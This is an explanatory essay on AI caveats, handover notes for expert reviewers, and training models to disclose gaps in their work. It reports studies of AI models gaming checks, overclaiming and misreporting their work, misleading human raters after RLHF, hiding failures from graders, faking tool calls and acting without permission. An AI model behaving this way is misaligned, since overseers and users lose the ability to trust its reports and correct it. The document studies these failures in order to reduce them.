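> The booking link isn't safe to send to real patients yet, because any patient who logs in can read other patients' treatment notes. I tried this with two invented patients, and one could open the other's notes. I have written a fix, but someone has to switch it on from the practice's database account, which I can't open. Could you ask whoever set up that account to do it? I will then repeat the test. Booking and cancelling worked in my tests, and you can keep trying them with invented patients.

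The revised caveat replaces "security hardening" with a plain description of what is missing and whom it affects. This change has the best support, because people in one experiment acted differently on a specific problem than on a vague suspicion, though none of them read a caveat. The revision also drops "may" because the model has observed the problem happening. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that "I'm not sure" helped by making people doubt wrong answers, which doesn't justify adding it to a known fact.

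For the exposed notes, the description of what is missing already makes the harm clear, but other gaps need a separate sentence to explain it. "There is no second copy of your records" may mean little to the owner until the model adds, "If somebody deletes the wrong table, you will lose every appointment." According to warning research, people have to understand a warning before they can act on it, which is the reason to spell out the harm. None of the experiments on AI caveats tested this separately.

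The caveat begins with the decision the owner is about to make. "Don't send the booking link to real patients yet" specifies an action and a time, while "before production" would mean little to someone who has never run a software project. Smith and colleagues' survey shows that people want to know the limits of use when stakes are high, but nobody in it had to act on such a limit. Putting the limit first is a judgement about what a hurried reader will see.

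The original caveat left out who should do the hardening. The new one gives the owner a single request to make of one person, and the model can write a separate technical note for that person. This part is an inference from a study by Steyvers and colleagues, whose participants learned which answers were doubtful but still couldn't improve on them.

The sentence about two invented patients serves the same purpose as a source, because it describes a test the owner can repeat without trusting the AI. Sources helped people reject wrong factual answers, but we don't know whether a repeatable test has the same effect on an app's owner. Most people won't run the test, so the caveat has to make sense without it.

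None of these experiments tested the four parts together. Microsoft warns in its design guidance that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and recommends testing them with a product's actual users. The shaded words backfired by making people agree with the AI more often.

### Caveats on sound work

Caveats can also scare people away from sound work. This risk is serious when a caveat comes from the model's general sense of doubt, which does a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a model that is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least certain answers, the model would have to withhold more than half of its correct ones.

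The same arithmetic applies if the model adds a caveat to those answers instead. Out of 1,000 answers, 750 are correct and 250 are wrong. At least 375 of the correct answers and about 230 of the wrong ones would get a caveat, so more than 60% of the caveats would be on correct answers. If every answer with a caveat began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", readers might reject nearly all of those answers.

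The evidence on targeted caveats is more reassuring. In the 2023 experiment on comparing cars, people also did two routine tasks on which the AI was mostly reliable. They were about as accurate on these with the confidence colours as without them, so the colours didn't discourage them from using good information.

Leaving out a caveat can also do harm. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Among those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. Building an app differs from seeking personal advice, and participants may have misreported what they did. But if app owners behave similarly, most of those who read "The app is ready for patients" will send patients the link.

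In the earlier illustrative figures, launching with exposed notes does an expected £5,000 of harm, and a day's delay costs £200. If the model only suspects that the notes are exposed, waiting a day is worthwhile when the chance of exposure is above 4% (£200 ÷ £5,000), so even a caveat that is usually wrong can be worth heeding. The real threshold is higher, because each false alarm makes the owner more likely to ignore the next caveat.

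For many gaps, the model can avoid that trade-off by running a test, such as the one with two invented patients. If it can't test something, it should say, "I have not been able to test whether a backup can be restored." That is more useful than "backups may be unreliable" because the owner learns that nobody has found a fault and which test is missing.

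## Passing AI work on to experts who must check it

In the caveat about the exposed notes, the model asked the physiotherapist to find whoever set up the practice's database account. Suppose that person is a freelance developer. The physiotherapist forwards the project folder and writes, "The AI says there's something to switch on in the database. Could you have a look?" The caveat, the test with two invented patients and the list of things the model never tested all stay in the chat.

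The developer is now the downstream expert, a person with the relevant skill who receives AI work from someone else and must check or repair it. If the app is of typical size, they open about 8,000 lines of unfamiliar code. They can eventually work out what the code does, but they can't tell which parts have been tested or whether the receptionist is supposed to see treatment notes. To be safe, they have to test everything, including what the model has already tested, and they spend hours rediscovering facts that the model had written down.

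Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, call this burden reviewability debt, meaning the work reviewers take on when AI-written code arrives without reasons, evidence or an owner. They distinguish it from correctness, because a correct change can be hard to review if nobody explains it, and an unfinished one can be easy to review if it comes with a clear aim and a list of what is uncertain. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) notes that reviewers' time is finite and shared, so reviewing one person's unchecked work leaves less time for everyone else's. Hurried reviewers can also miss defects in AI-written code because it looks competent.

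### What office workers report

The best-known estimate of this cost comes from a survey that the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab published in *Harvard Business Review* in September 2025. They coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), the researchers described such work to 1,150 US desk workers without using the word, and 40% said they had received some in the past month. Those workers reported spending an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes on each instance. The researchers used these times and the respondents' salaries to estimate a cost of $186 a month for each affected worker.

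BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* scales this up to a company with 10,000 employees:

$186 × 12 months × 10,000 employees × 0.40 = $8.93 million a year.

With a share of 41% the total is $9.15 million, so the published figure of $9 million doesn't depend on the rounding. The inputs are much less reliable than the arithmetic, because workers recalled how long they had spent and decided for themselves what counted as workslop. A single two-hour incident would cost $186 only if the worker earned about $96 an hour, so the typical affected worker probably dealt with more than one a month. BetterUp calls the total a floor because it leaves out damaged relationships and staff turnover, but the company sells coaching as a remedy.

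The estimate also lacks a comparison with bad work done without AI. Alex Liebscher, a research scientist at BetterUp, told the journalist Jacobs that the two hours were only about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. Counting only those 20 minutes lowers the monthly figure to $186 × 20 ÷ 116, or about $32, and the company's annual loss to about $1.5 million. That could be too low, because AI makes it easy to send documents that nobody would otherwise have written, and the full two hours spent on those are extra.

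Neither total subtracts the time that senders saved. If a sender saves an hour but a colleague has to spend 20 extra minutes on the work, the company still gains 40 minutes. The survey is therefore better evidence that senders shift work to colleagues than that companies lose $9 million.

A later preprint, *Workslop*, reports on a survey of 962 full-time US desk workers. Of these, 52.7% said they had sent at least some workslop, and 38% said they had received it, losing about 3.4 hours a month. These shares are so close to the 53% and 40% that BetterUp publishes that the two samples may overlap, in which case the preprint isn't independent confirmation. The share of people who admit to sending workslop also depends on how the question is worded. In Axios' version, only 18% of AI users admitted to sending AI content that was "unhelpful, low effort or low quality." BetterUp has since extended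 its survey to nearly 2,300 people in the US, Canada and the UK. Among the Canadian desk workers, 44% said they had received workslop, but this figure also relies on what people remember.

### Bug reports to curl

Open-source maintainers keep better records because much of their work happens in public. One of the best-documented projects is curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on phones, cars and games consoles. People who think they have found a security flaw in curl report it, and a small team checks whether they are right.

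Stenberg, curl's lead developer, estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that AI slop made up about 20% of that year's submissions, and that only about 5% of all submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. With one genuine flaw in every 20 reports, the team spent between 30 and 240 hours for each flaw it confirmed, and some of its members had perhaps three hours a week for curl. These are one maintainer's estimates, but he handled the reports.

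Some of the reports were elaborate fakes. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one from May 2025 that came with a demonstration of the attack and output from a debugging tool. The supposedly vulnerable function didn't exist, and the debugging output was made up. Early in 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

Since then the reports have become much more accurate, and the workload has grown. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), from April, says that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that 15–16% were confirmed as vulnerabilities. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared and that every recent report had involved AI to some extent. His weekly letter of October 24 mentions about ten new reports a day. His slides for a talk that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026),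 give the time per issue as hours to days and add that better reports take longer. A reviewer can dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist as soon as they look for it, but has to investigate a plausible one fully.

The fullest count comes from a single batch. On November 5, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that curl had chosen to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

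| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to a real problem, but only five were labelled correctly, partly because curl has become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. The one report that was completely wrong had the issue backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. Many reports included a way to reproduce the problem, and some included a patch, but the team usually had to work through a text that Stenberg found far too long and then write the fix itself. Thirteen days after the email, eleven of the bugs had still not been dealt with.

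Stenberg's slides also quote an example from Contrast Security, a security software company. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, an engineer would need 1,780 hours to assess them, which the company prices at $128,000. The half hour is an assumption and the company has a commercial interest, but even at three minutes per finding, checking would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

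### Code review, courts and repair work

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) examined open-source projects after GitHub introduced Copilot, its AI coding assistant. The core contributors who maintain these projects reviewed 6.5% more code, and their own contributions fell by 19%. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than code written by people.

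Giving reviewers their own AI hasn't solved this. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer in 2025. Reviews of human contributions became more efficient, but bot contributions took longer to review and accept. Maintainers had more work overall because submissions rose sharply after adoption. Human submissions later declined, but the increase in bot submissions lasted.

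Newcomers can be harmed as well. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), one maintainer says their project has blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years, and another says theirs has stopped assigning tasks to anyone.

There are well-known court cases, but little measurement of the time lost. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. The opposing lawyers had looked for the decisions and couldn't find them. The fine doesn't measure how many hours they or the court spent looking.

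Evidence on repair work is also anecdotal. *Is AI-generated 'workslop' to blame for a lack of productivity gains?* (Nolan, 2025) mentions freelancers who say clients hire them, often at premium rates, to clean up AI-written text and code. Such accounts show that the work exists, but not what the physiotherapist would normally have to pay to get an AI-built app repaired. The bill probably depends heavily on how much the developer doing the repair has to find out alone. A developer who catches a false report from their own agent can at least question the agent, but an expert who receives the work later usually can't.

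### What reviewers need from the sender

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code review experience, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes. Few objected to AI authorship in itself. When asked what would make them postpone or skip a review, they most often named gaps that a short note could fill.

| Reason to postpone or skip the review | Reviewers | What a note could supply |
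|---|---|---|
| Vague or generic AI-written description | 64.9% | The purpose of the work, in two sentences |
| Very large change, not divided up | 51.0% | Which files to read first |
| Changed behaviour without tests | 51.0% | What was checked and how |
| Unfamiliar code without context or reasons | 46.4% | The assumptions behind it |
| Sender has not replied to earlier comments | 33.9% | Somebody who will answer questions |

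Passing tests helped, but many reviewers still wanted an explanation. When a person had tidied up code without meaning to change its behaviour, 52.3% of the reviewers would probably have accepted the change without further explanation, compared with 19.7% when an AI had made the same change. The real difference may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation. For code that handles logins or security, few reviewers would accept an unexplained change from either a person (8.4%) or an AI (5.4%). The booking app's access check is code of this kind, so a careful developer would want an explanation whoever wrote it.

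Office workers want similar things. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked 1,534 people at Microsoft what they considered good and bad practice when a colleague's AI-assisted work reached them. In 63.6% of the answers, people said the sender should read and verify the work before passing it on. In 18.9%, they complained that senders saved time by leaving the checking, cutting or rewriting to the recipient. Only 4.8% asked senders to spell out what they had checked, but the question was open-ended, so this figure includes only people who raised the point unprompted.

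They found that these workers don't count a label such as "please verify" as disclosure. Recipients take it to mean that the sender hasn't done the checking and is leaving it to them, and they think less of the sender for it. A handover note therefore has to report checks that somebody has already made.

In 21.8% of the answers, people also said senders should understand the work well enough to explain it and answer for it, which is harder for the physiotherapist to do. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) sorts developers' complaints about AI into categories, one of which covers people who can't evaluate what their own AI produced. Stenberg suspects that some curl contributors paste in long AI explanations because they don't understand the change either.

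"Don't send what you don't understand" is a reasonable rule for a colleague or a volunteer contributor, but it makes no sense for a client who goes to an expert because they don't understand the work. The physiotherapist can explain what the practice needs and answer questions about it. The technical explanation has to come from the model, in a form that still reaches the developer after the chat is closed.

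### A handover note for the booking app

The model can put that explanation in the work itself. In a software project it can be a file next to the code, in a report the first page, and in a spreadsheet a separate sheet. It should cover the purpose, what the model checked and how, the known gaps, the assumptions, and questions for the expert. For the booking app it could read:

> This is version 12 of a booking app for a physiotherapy practice. An AI model wrote the app and this note. No developer has reviewed either.
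>
> About 400 patients will use the app to book appointments and read their own treatment notes over the internet. It holds only invented patients, and should continue to do so until gap 1 is closed.
>
> I tested a copy of the app, not the live version. When two patients booked the same slot at the same moment, only one booking succeeded, in all 20 attempts. The double-booking test repeats this check. Cancelling an appointment freed the slot.
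>
> The app has three known gaps:
> 1. Any patient who logs in can read every patient's notes. For example, test patient 1 can open test patient 2's notes. I have written an access rule, but I have never run it because it needs the practice's database account.
> 2. There are no backups.
> 3. I have not tested the app with a screen reader.
>
> I assumed that the receptionist can see appointments but not notes. The owner has not confirmed this.
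>
> I have two questions for you. Can anyone reach the notes without going through the app? Can the current hosting plan restore a single deleted table?
>
> I suggest starting with the access rule and the notes page. The owner can answer questions about how the practice works.

This is much shorter than the reports that curl receives. Stenberg says a good report starts with a person's brief explanation of the problem, with the full version attached. The physiotherapist could likewise add a line of their own at the top, such as "I need this working before the new term, and I can't read the code."

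The note gives steps to reproduce the first gap and leaves the developer to decide how serious it is. In the curl project's experience, AI is good at giving such steps but still poor at judging how serious a problem is. The note also uses technical terms that the caveat for the physiotherapist avoided, because the developer knows them.

The developer shouldn't trust the section on checks without testing it, since Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in more than a third of the work reports they examined. Running the double-booking test takes a minute. If it fails, the developer knows not to rely on the rest of the note, and if it passes, they have a reason to start with the gaps. The version number helps them notice if somebody has changed the app since the model wrote the note. The model should update the note whenever it changes the code, because an outdated note could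 send the developer to the wrong place.

A note like this is dangerous in a public code repository because attackers can use its list of unfixed security holes to break in. If the project is public, the model should leave that list out of the published files and give it to the owner separately to send privately.

The same five parts work for a document. In a note on the tenancy agreement, the model would name the country the landlord gave, list the clauses it checked against current law and those it couldn't confirm, and ask the lawyer about the unconfirmed ones.

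None of these studies tested such a handover note. The reviewers described what they would want, which may differ from what would save them time. The main reason to include the note is that the model already has the information, and writing it down takes almost no effort compared with an hour of a developer's work.

### Why senders may delete the note

A sender can easily delete the note, and some will have a reason to. Choudhuri and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who disclosed their use of AI lost trust and seemed less competent to others. Someone like an employee in *The Fabricated Front* (2026) won't attach a note saying that an AI model wrote the work, because they already try to hide it. Before passing on an AI-written report, this employee removes filler, replaces words they wouldn't use, and may even add a grammatical error so that colleagues will think a human wrote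 it.

Asking people to declare their use of AI may not help for long. The curl project once added a question about AI use to its security report form. Brockmeier writes that this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI. The project also tried banning people who used AI, so an honest answer could lead to a ban.

People usually argue that disclosure protects the sender. BetterUp reports that in the workslop survey, 42% of recipients saw the sender as less trustworthy and 32% didn't want to work with that person again. Recipients were reacting to poor work, whether or not the sender had admitted using AI. Choudhuri and colleagues also describe recipients searching work with undeclared AI use for signs that a person had read it, and treating stock phrases as evidence of neglect. A sender who passes on a list of known gaps can at least show later that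 they didn't hide them.

This reply is only partly convincing, because disclosing a gap loses goodwill immediately but offers protection only if somebody finds the problem. Suppose an analyst would lose goodwill worth £50 by keeping the note, and £500 by being caught hiding a known gap. With these invented figures, keeping the note is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is above 10%. An analyst who expects nobody to look closely may well delete it. The physiotherapist has much less to lose, since no developer expects a physiotherapist to have written the code, and the note could make the repair cheaper.

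Employers can influence this decision more than a model can. In the preprint, people were more likely to send workslop if they didn't feel safe admitting problems at work (low psychological safety) or if their organisation encouraged AI use. The survey can't show that either factor caused the behaviour, but it suggests that managers who want to see the list of gaps shouldn't punish people for including one.

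Companies that make AI tools can include the handover note in every exported project unless the owner removes it. They shouldn't hide it from owners, who are entitled to know what they are sending. The model can also record the most serious gap somewhere equally visible, by adding a test that fails as long as one patient can open another's notes. Two thirds of the reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey wanted AI-written code to pass its tests before they would look at it, so a developer who runs the tests first will learn about the exposed patient notes even if the handover note is gone.

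## Training models to disclose gaps

The physiotherapist won't ask for a list of gaps or a handover note, so the model has to supply them unprompted. Developers shape such habits largely through reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The grader can be a program, another AI model or a person. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and its predictions are used as the score.

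Training like this can only reward what the grader notices. Suppose the grader reads the work report on the booking app but never opens the app. "Patients can book appointments and open only their own notes" sounds like a better, more finished job than "Patients can book appointments, but I haven't tested whether they can open each other's notes," even if the agent did the same work.

### When an overclaim pays

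Suppose the grader gives an honest report of partial work 0.6, an overclaim 1 if it goes unnoticed, and a detected overclaim 0. These numbers are illustrative. If the grader detects a share *d* of overclaims, an overclaim earns on average

1 × (1 − *d*) + 0 × *d* = 1 − *d*.

That is more than 0.6 whenever *d* is below 40%. If a grader catches three overclaims in ten, the average reward for an overclaim is still 0.7, so training will make overclaims more common.

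A harsher penalty discourages overclaiming. If a detected overclaim scores −1, overclaiming averages 1 − 2*d* and beats an honest report only when the detection rate *d* is below 20%. Raising the honest report's score to 0.8 while still scoring detected overclaims at 0 gives the same threshold. But if an honest report of half-finished work scores almost as much as finished work, training gives the model little incentive to finish.

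Penalties can also push the model from false claims to omissions, which are harder to detect. Suppose the grader catches half of all overclaims but only a tenth of omissions, and both score −1 when caught and 1 otherwise. The average overclaim then scores 0, the honest report 0.6 and the average omission 0.8. The model would learn to leave the notes out of its report instead of saying that they are private.

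### Raters who see part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what happened. Let *G* be how good an agent's behaviour really is, and *G*obs how good a rater believes it is from what they saw. If training is set up as if raters see everything, it maximises *G*obs. A rater's overestimate is the amount by which *G*obs exceeds *G*, and an underestimate is the amount by which it falls short.

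They proved that when the behaviour that looks best to raters isn't actually the best, it must have at least one of two faults. The first, which they call deceptive inflation, is increasing raters' overestimates in order to look better. The second, overjustification, is giving up real value so that raters don't underestimate the behaviour. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, and that raters choose by a standard formula for slightly noisy preferences.

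In two deliberately simple examples, an agent installs two software packages and the rater sees only a log. In the first, a failed installation produces an error message unless the agent has added a command that discards errors. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the agent may have skipped it or hidden a failure. When the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, the agent learns to hide failures. In the second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the rater suspects that the agent skipped it, the agent learns to print a long log that nobody wants to read.

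The same could happen with reports on the booking app. The model learns not to mention backups if raters assume they are fine whenever a report leaves them out, and it learns to pad the report with reassurance if raters suspect a problem with anything left out.

The learning process found the best behaviour in three of four cases when Lang and colleagues gave it a correct description of what a simulated rater saw and believed. Nobody has such a description of a real rater. The theory also assumes that raters see traces of events and that the agent never tells them about those events. A work report gives the model a more direct way to influence the rater, so the real problem is probably worse than the theory implies.

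Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the effect on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to evaluate each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could run their own tests.

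| Task and source of the training score | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored from people's judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, scored from votes on a public chatbot site | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, scored on two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The question-answering model learned to defend wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programming model produced code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't being careless.

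Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the output was correct. Those models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which is good evidence that the grading was at fault. The models were small and are now old, and the programming score came from tests chosen to imitate the students' habits, not from the students. But the students could at least write a test, while the physiotherapist would have only the report.

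Lang and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence of deceptive inflation, and later work has used both papers to explain why models give false reports of their work. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may score a report of partial coverage below one that claims a complete review. If so, training would penalise disclosure. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, measured how often agents overclaim when reviewing files, but it couldn't test why.

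### Two explanations of overclaiming

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that models often try to look as if they have done well, sometimes at the expense of doing well. On large jobs, Claude Opus 4.5 would skip the harder parts and then list at length everything it had done. It sometimes included a section on limitations that didn't make clear it had skipped part of the task. When Greenblatt asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

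Greenblatt suspects that the models learned a collection of habits rather than a coherent plan to deceive. He thinks they learned these habits mainly because graders rewarded them on tasks that are hard to check. One guess is that training rewarded models for skipping the parts of a task where failure would be obvious and not mentioning that they had. This account rests on his experience with unusually difficult and autonomous tasks, mostly with two models, and outsiders can't inspect how the companies graded tasks in training. He gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought something similar would very likely persist in work whose quality even experts disagree about.

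Smyth and colleagues describe a rival explanation in which the graders made no mistakes. The training tasks may have been easy enough that the model always did the work it reported. Doing the work and saying it was done would then have earned identical scores, so training could not favour one over the other. A model that had learned only to say the work was done would seem honest until it was given a job with 240 tedious files.

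The explanations call for different remedies. If graders rewarded false claims, developers need better graders. But better grading of the same tasks won't help if the work in those tasks always matched what the model claimed about it. In that case, developers need to add tasks where the work can fall short of the claim.

Some evidence favours the first explanation. In *why do models task game*, Singh, Nanda and Rajamanoharan (2026) found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's cheating depended on whether it believed anyone was overseeing it, how capable it thought the grader was, and whether partial success earned points. In one task, the model had to make a chart load in under 150 milliseconds without changing its appearance. An honest version took 224 milliseconds. The model noted several times that the automatic checks wouldn't compare the charts, then submitted a version that took 143 milliseconds but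 matched the original on only 7.7% of the output. Its description of the changes didn't mention the difference. A model that had merely learned to announce success would have no reason to consider what the checks covered. But this behaviour appeared in only 2 of 77 attempts, and the researchers don't say how much of the cheating it accounts for.

OverclaimBench offers some support for the second explanation. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, which suggests that the claim didn't depend on how much they had read. The same pattern could also appear if graders never checked the claims. Both explanations may be true of the same model.

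### What an instruction can do

Before paying for new training, a developer can try simply asking for caveats. Any training method should be compared with this much cheaper alternative.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) shows that models' causal caution depends strongly on how a request is worded. Causal caution means declining to say that one thing caused another when the evidence shows only that they occurred together. Okumura wrote six scenarios about organisations adopting generative AI, each with a flaw such as a missing control group, and put them to four models in two ways. The models kept their caution in 91.7% to 100% of answers when the request invited academic scrutiny, but in 6.7% to 18.3% when it asked for practical advice. Among practical requests for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, only one answer in 200 was cautious.

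The models then received a one-sentence follow-up prompt to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, and caution returned in 71.4% to 100% of answers. The models could evidently recognise the problem but tended not to mention it to somebody who wanted to act. Okumura suspects that training for helpfulness is responsible, though the experiment didn't vary training. A manager who doesn't know about the flaw would also have no reason to write that follow-up, since it names the flaw.

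A more general instruction can work too. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 records of an agent's work. In each, the agent had sent a broad query whose results never arrived, and the user then asked a question that only those results could answer. Without added instructions, 73 answers didn't mention that the results were missing. Adding "Be honest in your response" cut this to 9. Rocchia also tested a copy of each record in which the results had arrived, and an AI judge found no answers that wrongly claimed data was missing.

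But most of the improvement was modest. The instruction raised the number of answers with a caveat from 25 to 83, but those answers still used the old, narrower data, and few said plainly that the question had no answer yet.

Instructions to be honest have less effect when honesty conflicts with another goal. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents had to pursue a goal while keeping the reason for it confidential. Of 100 agents told to be honest, 28 made false claims, compared with 30 without the instruction. In the main experiment, 20 agents acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false and made it anyway, and 18 of the 20 first talked themselves out of the doubt. Guo and colleagues' agents also hid many failures after being told to report problems. Developers who want models to disclose gaps under pressure will probably need to train them to do so.

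### Impossible tasks

One method is to train the agent on impossible tasks. The developer takes an ordinary task and removes something it needs, such as a file or a working tool, without telling the agent. Because the developer broke the task, the grader can treat any claim of success as false and give it a low score. A report that names the obstacle gets a high score. With this method, *d* in the reward example is close to 100%.

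Guo and colleagues give examples of what such a grader would penalise. One agent looked for a drug dose, recorded "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific dose. Some of the agents that invented a missing report then analysed it as if it were real.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for honestly admitting failure. In OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, including false claims of a complete review in 48.4%.

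Those figures don't show that the training failed. OverclaimBench didn't test a version of GPT-5.6 without the training, whose rate might have been higher or the same. The tasks also differed from those in training, because an agent in OverclaimBench could have read every file. A model may learn to admit that a file doesn't exist without learning to admit that it stopped reading after 85 files. Developers could also train models on long, tedious tasks that are possible, and check which parts the agent did.

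Training needs to include tasks the model can finish, or it may learn that giving up is rewarded. Even then, the grader has to treat honest failure differently from cheating. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) describes a small model that scored zero on all three attempts at a coding task. Its reports were honest, and two of them said it had failed. A grader that uses only the scores can't distinguish this model from one that failed and lied.

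### Graders that read the transcript

To reward honest reports, a grader must check more than the finished work. In a training task from *EnvOpt* (2026), an agent had to deliver some audio clips by an authorised route and report the delivery status. In two recorded attempts, the agent tried to deliver them without permission and the tool refused. One reply apologised for the error, while the other claimed that the agent had delivered the clips. Both received full reward because the grader checked only the final state, not the record of what had happened.

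A better grader would check the agent's report against the transcript, as FaithDetector does. It would also score the report separately from the work, as *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* recommends. Many training methods give the whole attempt a single score, so if an agent repairs nine pages and says it repaired ten, training can reinforce the false claim along with the repairs.

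If the grader caught 87% of false claims, as FaithDetector did, an overclaim would earn 0.13 on average, far less than the 0.6 for honesty. But the detection rate would probably fall during training, because training would reinforce the overclaims the grader misses. Wen and colleagues' models learned to get past human evaluators this way. Greenblatt has seen AI reviewers accept misleading write-ups even when told to look for the exact type of cheating involved.

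Agents may also tamper with the transcript. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of the agents expected a grader to read their records, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The grader therefore needs records that the agent can't write or edit, such as the signed test results in *Signed RL Environments*.

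In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) provide the clearest experimental evidence that checking matters. They trained small models on logic puzzles about whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. The model could always earn a modest reward by answering yes without proof. For an unsolvable puzzle, the honest answer was no, and it earned a larger reward if a checker accepted the model's working. In a second version, the honest answer was rewarded at random, with the same average reward at the start of training.

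The researchers compared nine pairs of training runs in which bluffing initially earned slightly more reward than honesty. In each pair, one run gave rewards at random and the other used a checker that rewarded only sound working. All nine runs with random rewards ended in almost constant bluffing. Of the nine with the checker, five stayed honest or returned to honesty, and two more ended in between. The checker's rewards made the models better at sound working, and in some runs honesty began to earn more reward than bluffing before the model had stopped trying to be honest.

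In ten of the bluffing models, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could still separate the solvable puzzles from the unsolvable ones, so the models still held that information. The result may not carry over to a leading model building a booking app, because these models had only about three billion parameters and the puzzles are a very different task.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

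A grader can also reward the model for stating how sure it is. Suppose the model says there is a chance *c* that its access check works. The grader tests the check, then gives a score of 1 − (1 − *c*)² if it works and 1 − *c*² if it doesn't. If the real chance is 70%, the model's average score depends on what it says:

| Stated confidence | Average score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.79 |
| 100% | 0.70 |

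A proper scoring rule gives the model its highest expected score when it reports the true probability of a gap, whatever that probability is. Scoring an answer this way requires knowing whether the gap exists, so the developer has to build training apps with known gaps and ask about each one. If no question covers backups, for example, the model won't learn to mention them.

A simpler reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)λ on average, so it does better by answering when λ is below *p* / (1 − *p*). Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on school maths with a small model that got 70.1% of its answers right, which put the break-even penalty at about 2.3. With a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering even though this was above break-even, because its accuracy can improve during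 training. With a penalty of about 9, it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems and saying "I don't know" to the rest, including many it could have answered correctly.

### Confessions

OpenAI's confessions method adds a second report and leaves the main one unchanged. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises the original work by Joglekar and colleagues (2025). The model first completes its task and answers the user, then writes a confession about what it did. A grader scores the confession for honesty, separately from the task. In the reward example, a main report with an undetected overclaim would still earn 1. Admitting the overclaim in the confession would not reduce that reward and would earn a further one. The trained models seldom failed to confess when they had misbehaved.

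This removes the reason to hide a gap in the confession, but not in the main report. The physiotherapist would benefit only if the company behind the app-building tool displayed the confession, or sent it back to the agent and told it to correct the report. The method also changes the model that does the work, so training for honesty could in theory make the work worse. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by confining the honesty training to a small add-on that developers switch off while the model works.

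Asking a model for a separate record without training it to produce one adds much less. Rocchia had GPT-5.6 Sol attach a form with a section for unresolved items. In 70% to 71% of cases where the results had never arrived, the model wrote on the form that nothing was unresolved. In the second of two experiments, the form mentioned the missing results in 30 cases, and the main answer also mentioned them in all 30. Confessions may work because they are rewarded separately, but they also differ from Rocchia's forms in other ways, such as coming after the answer.

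### Caveats on everything

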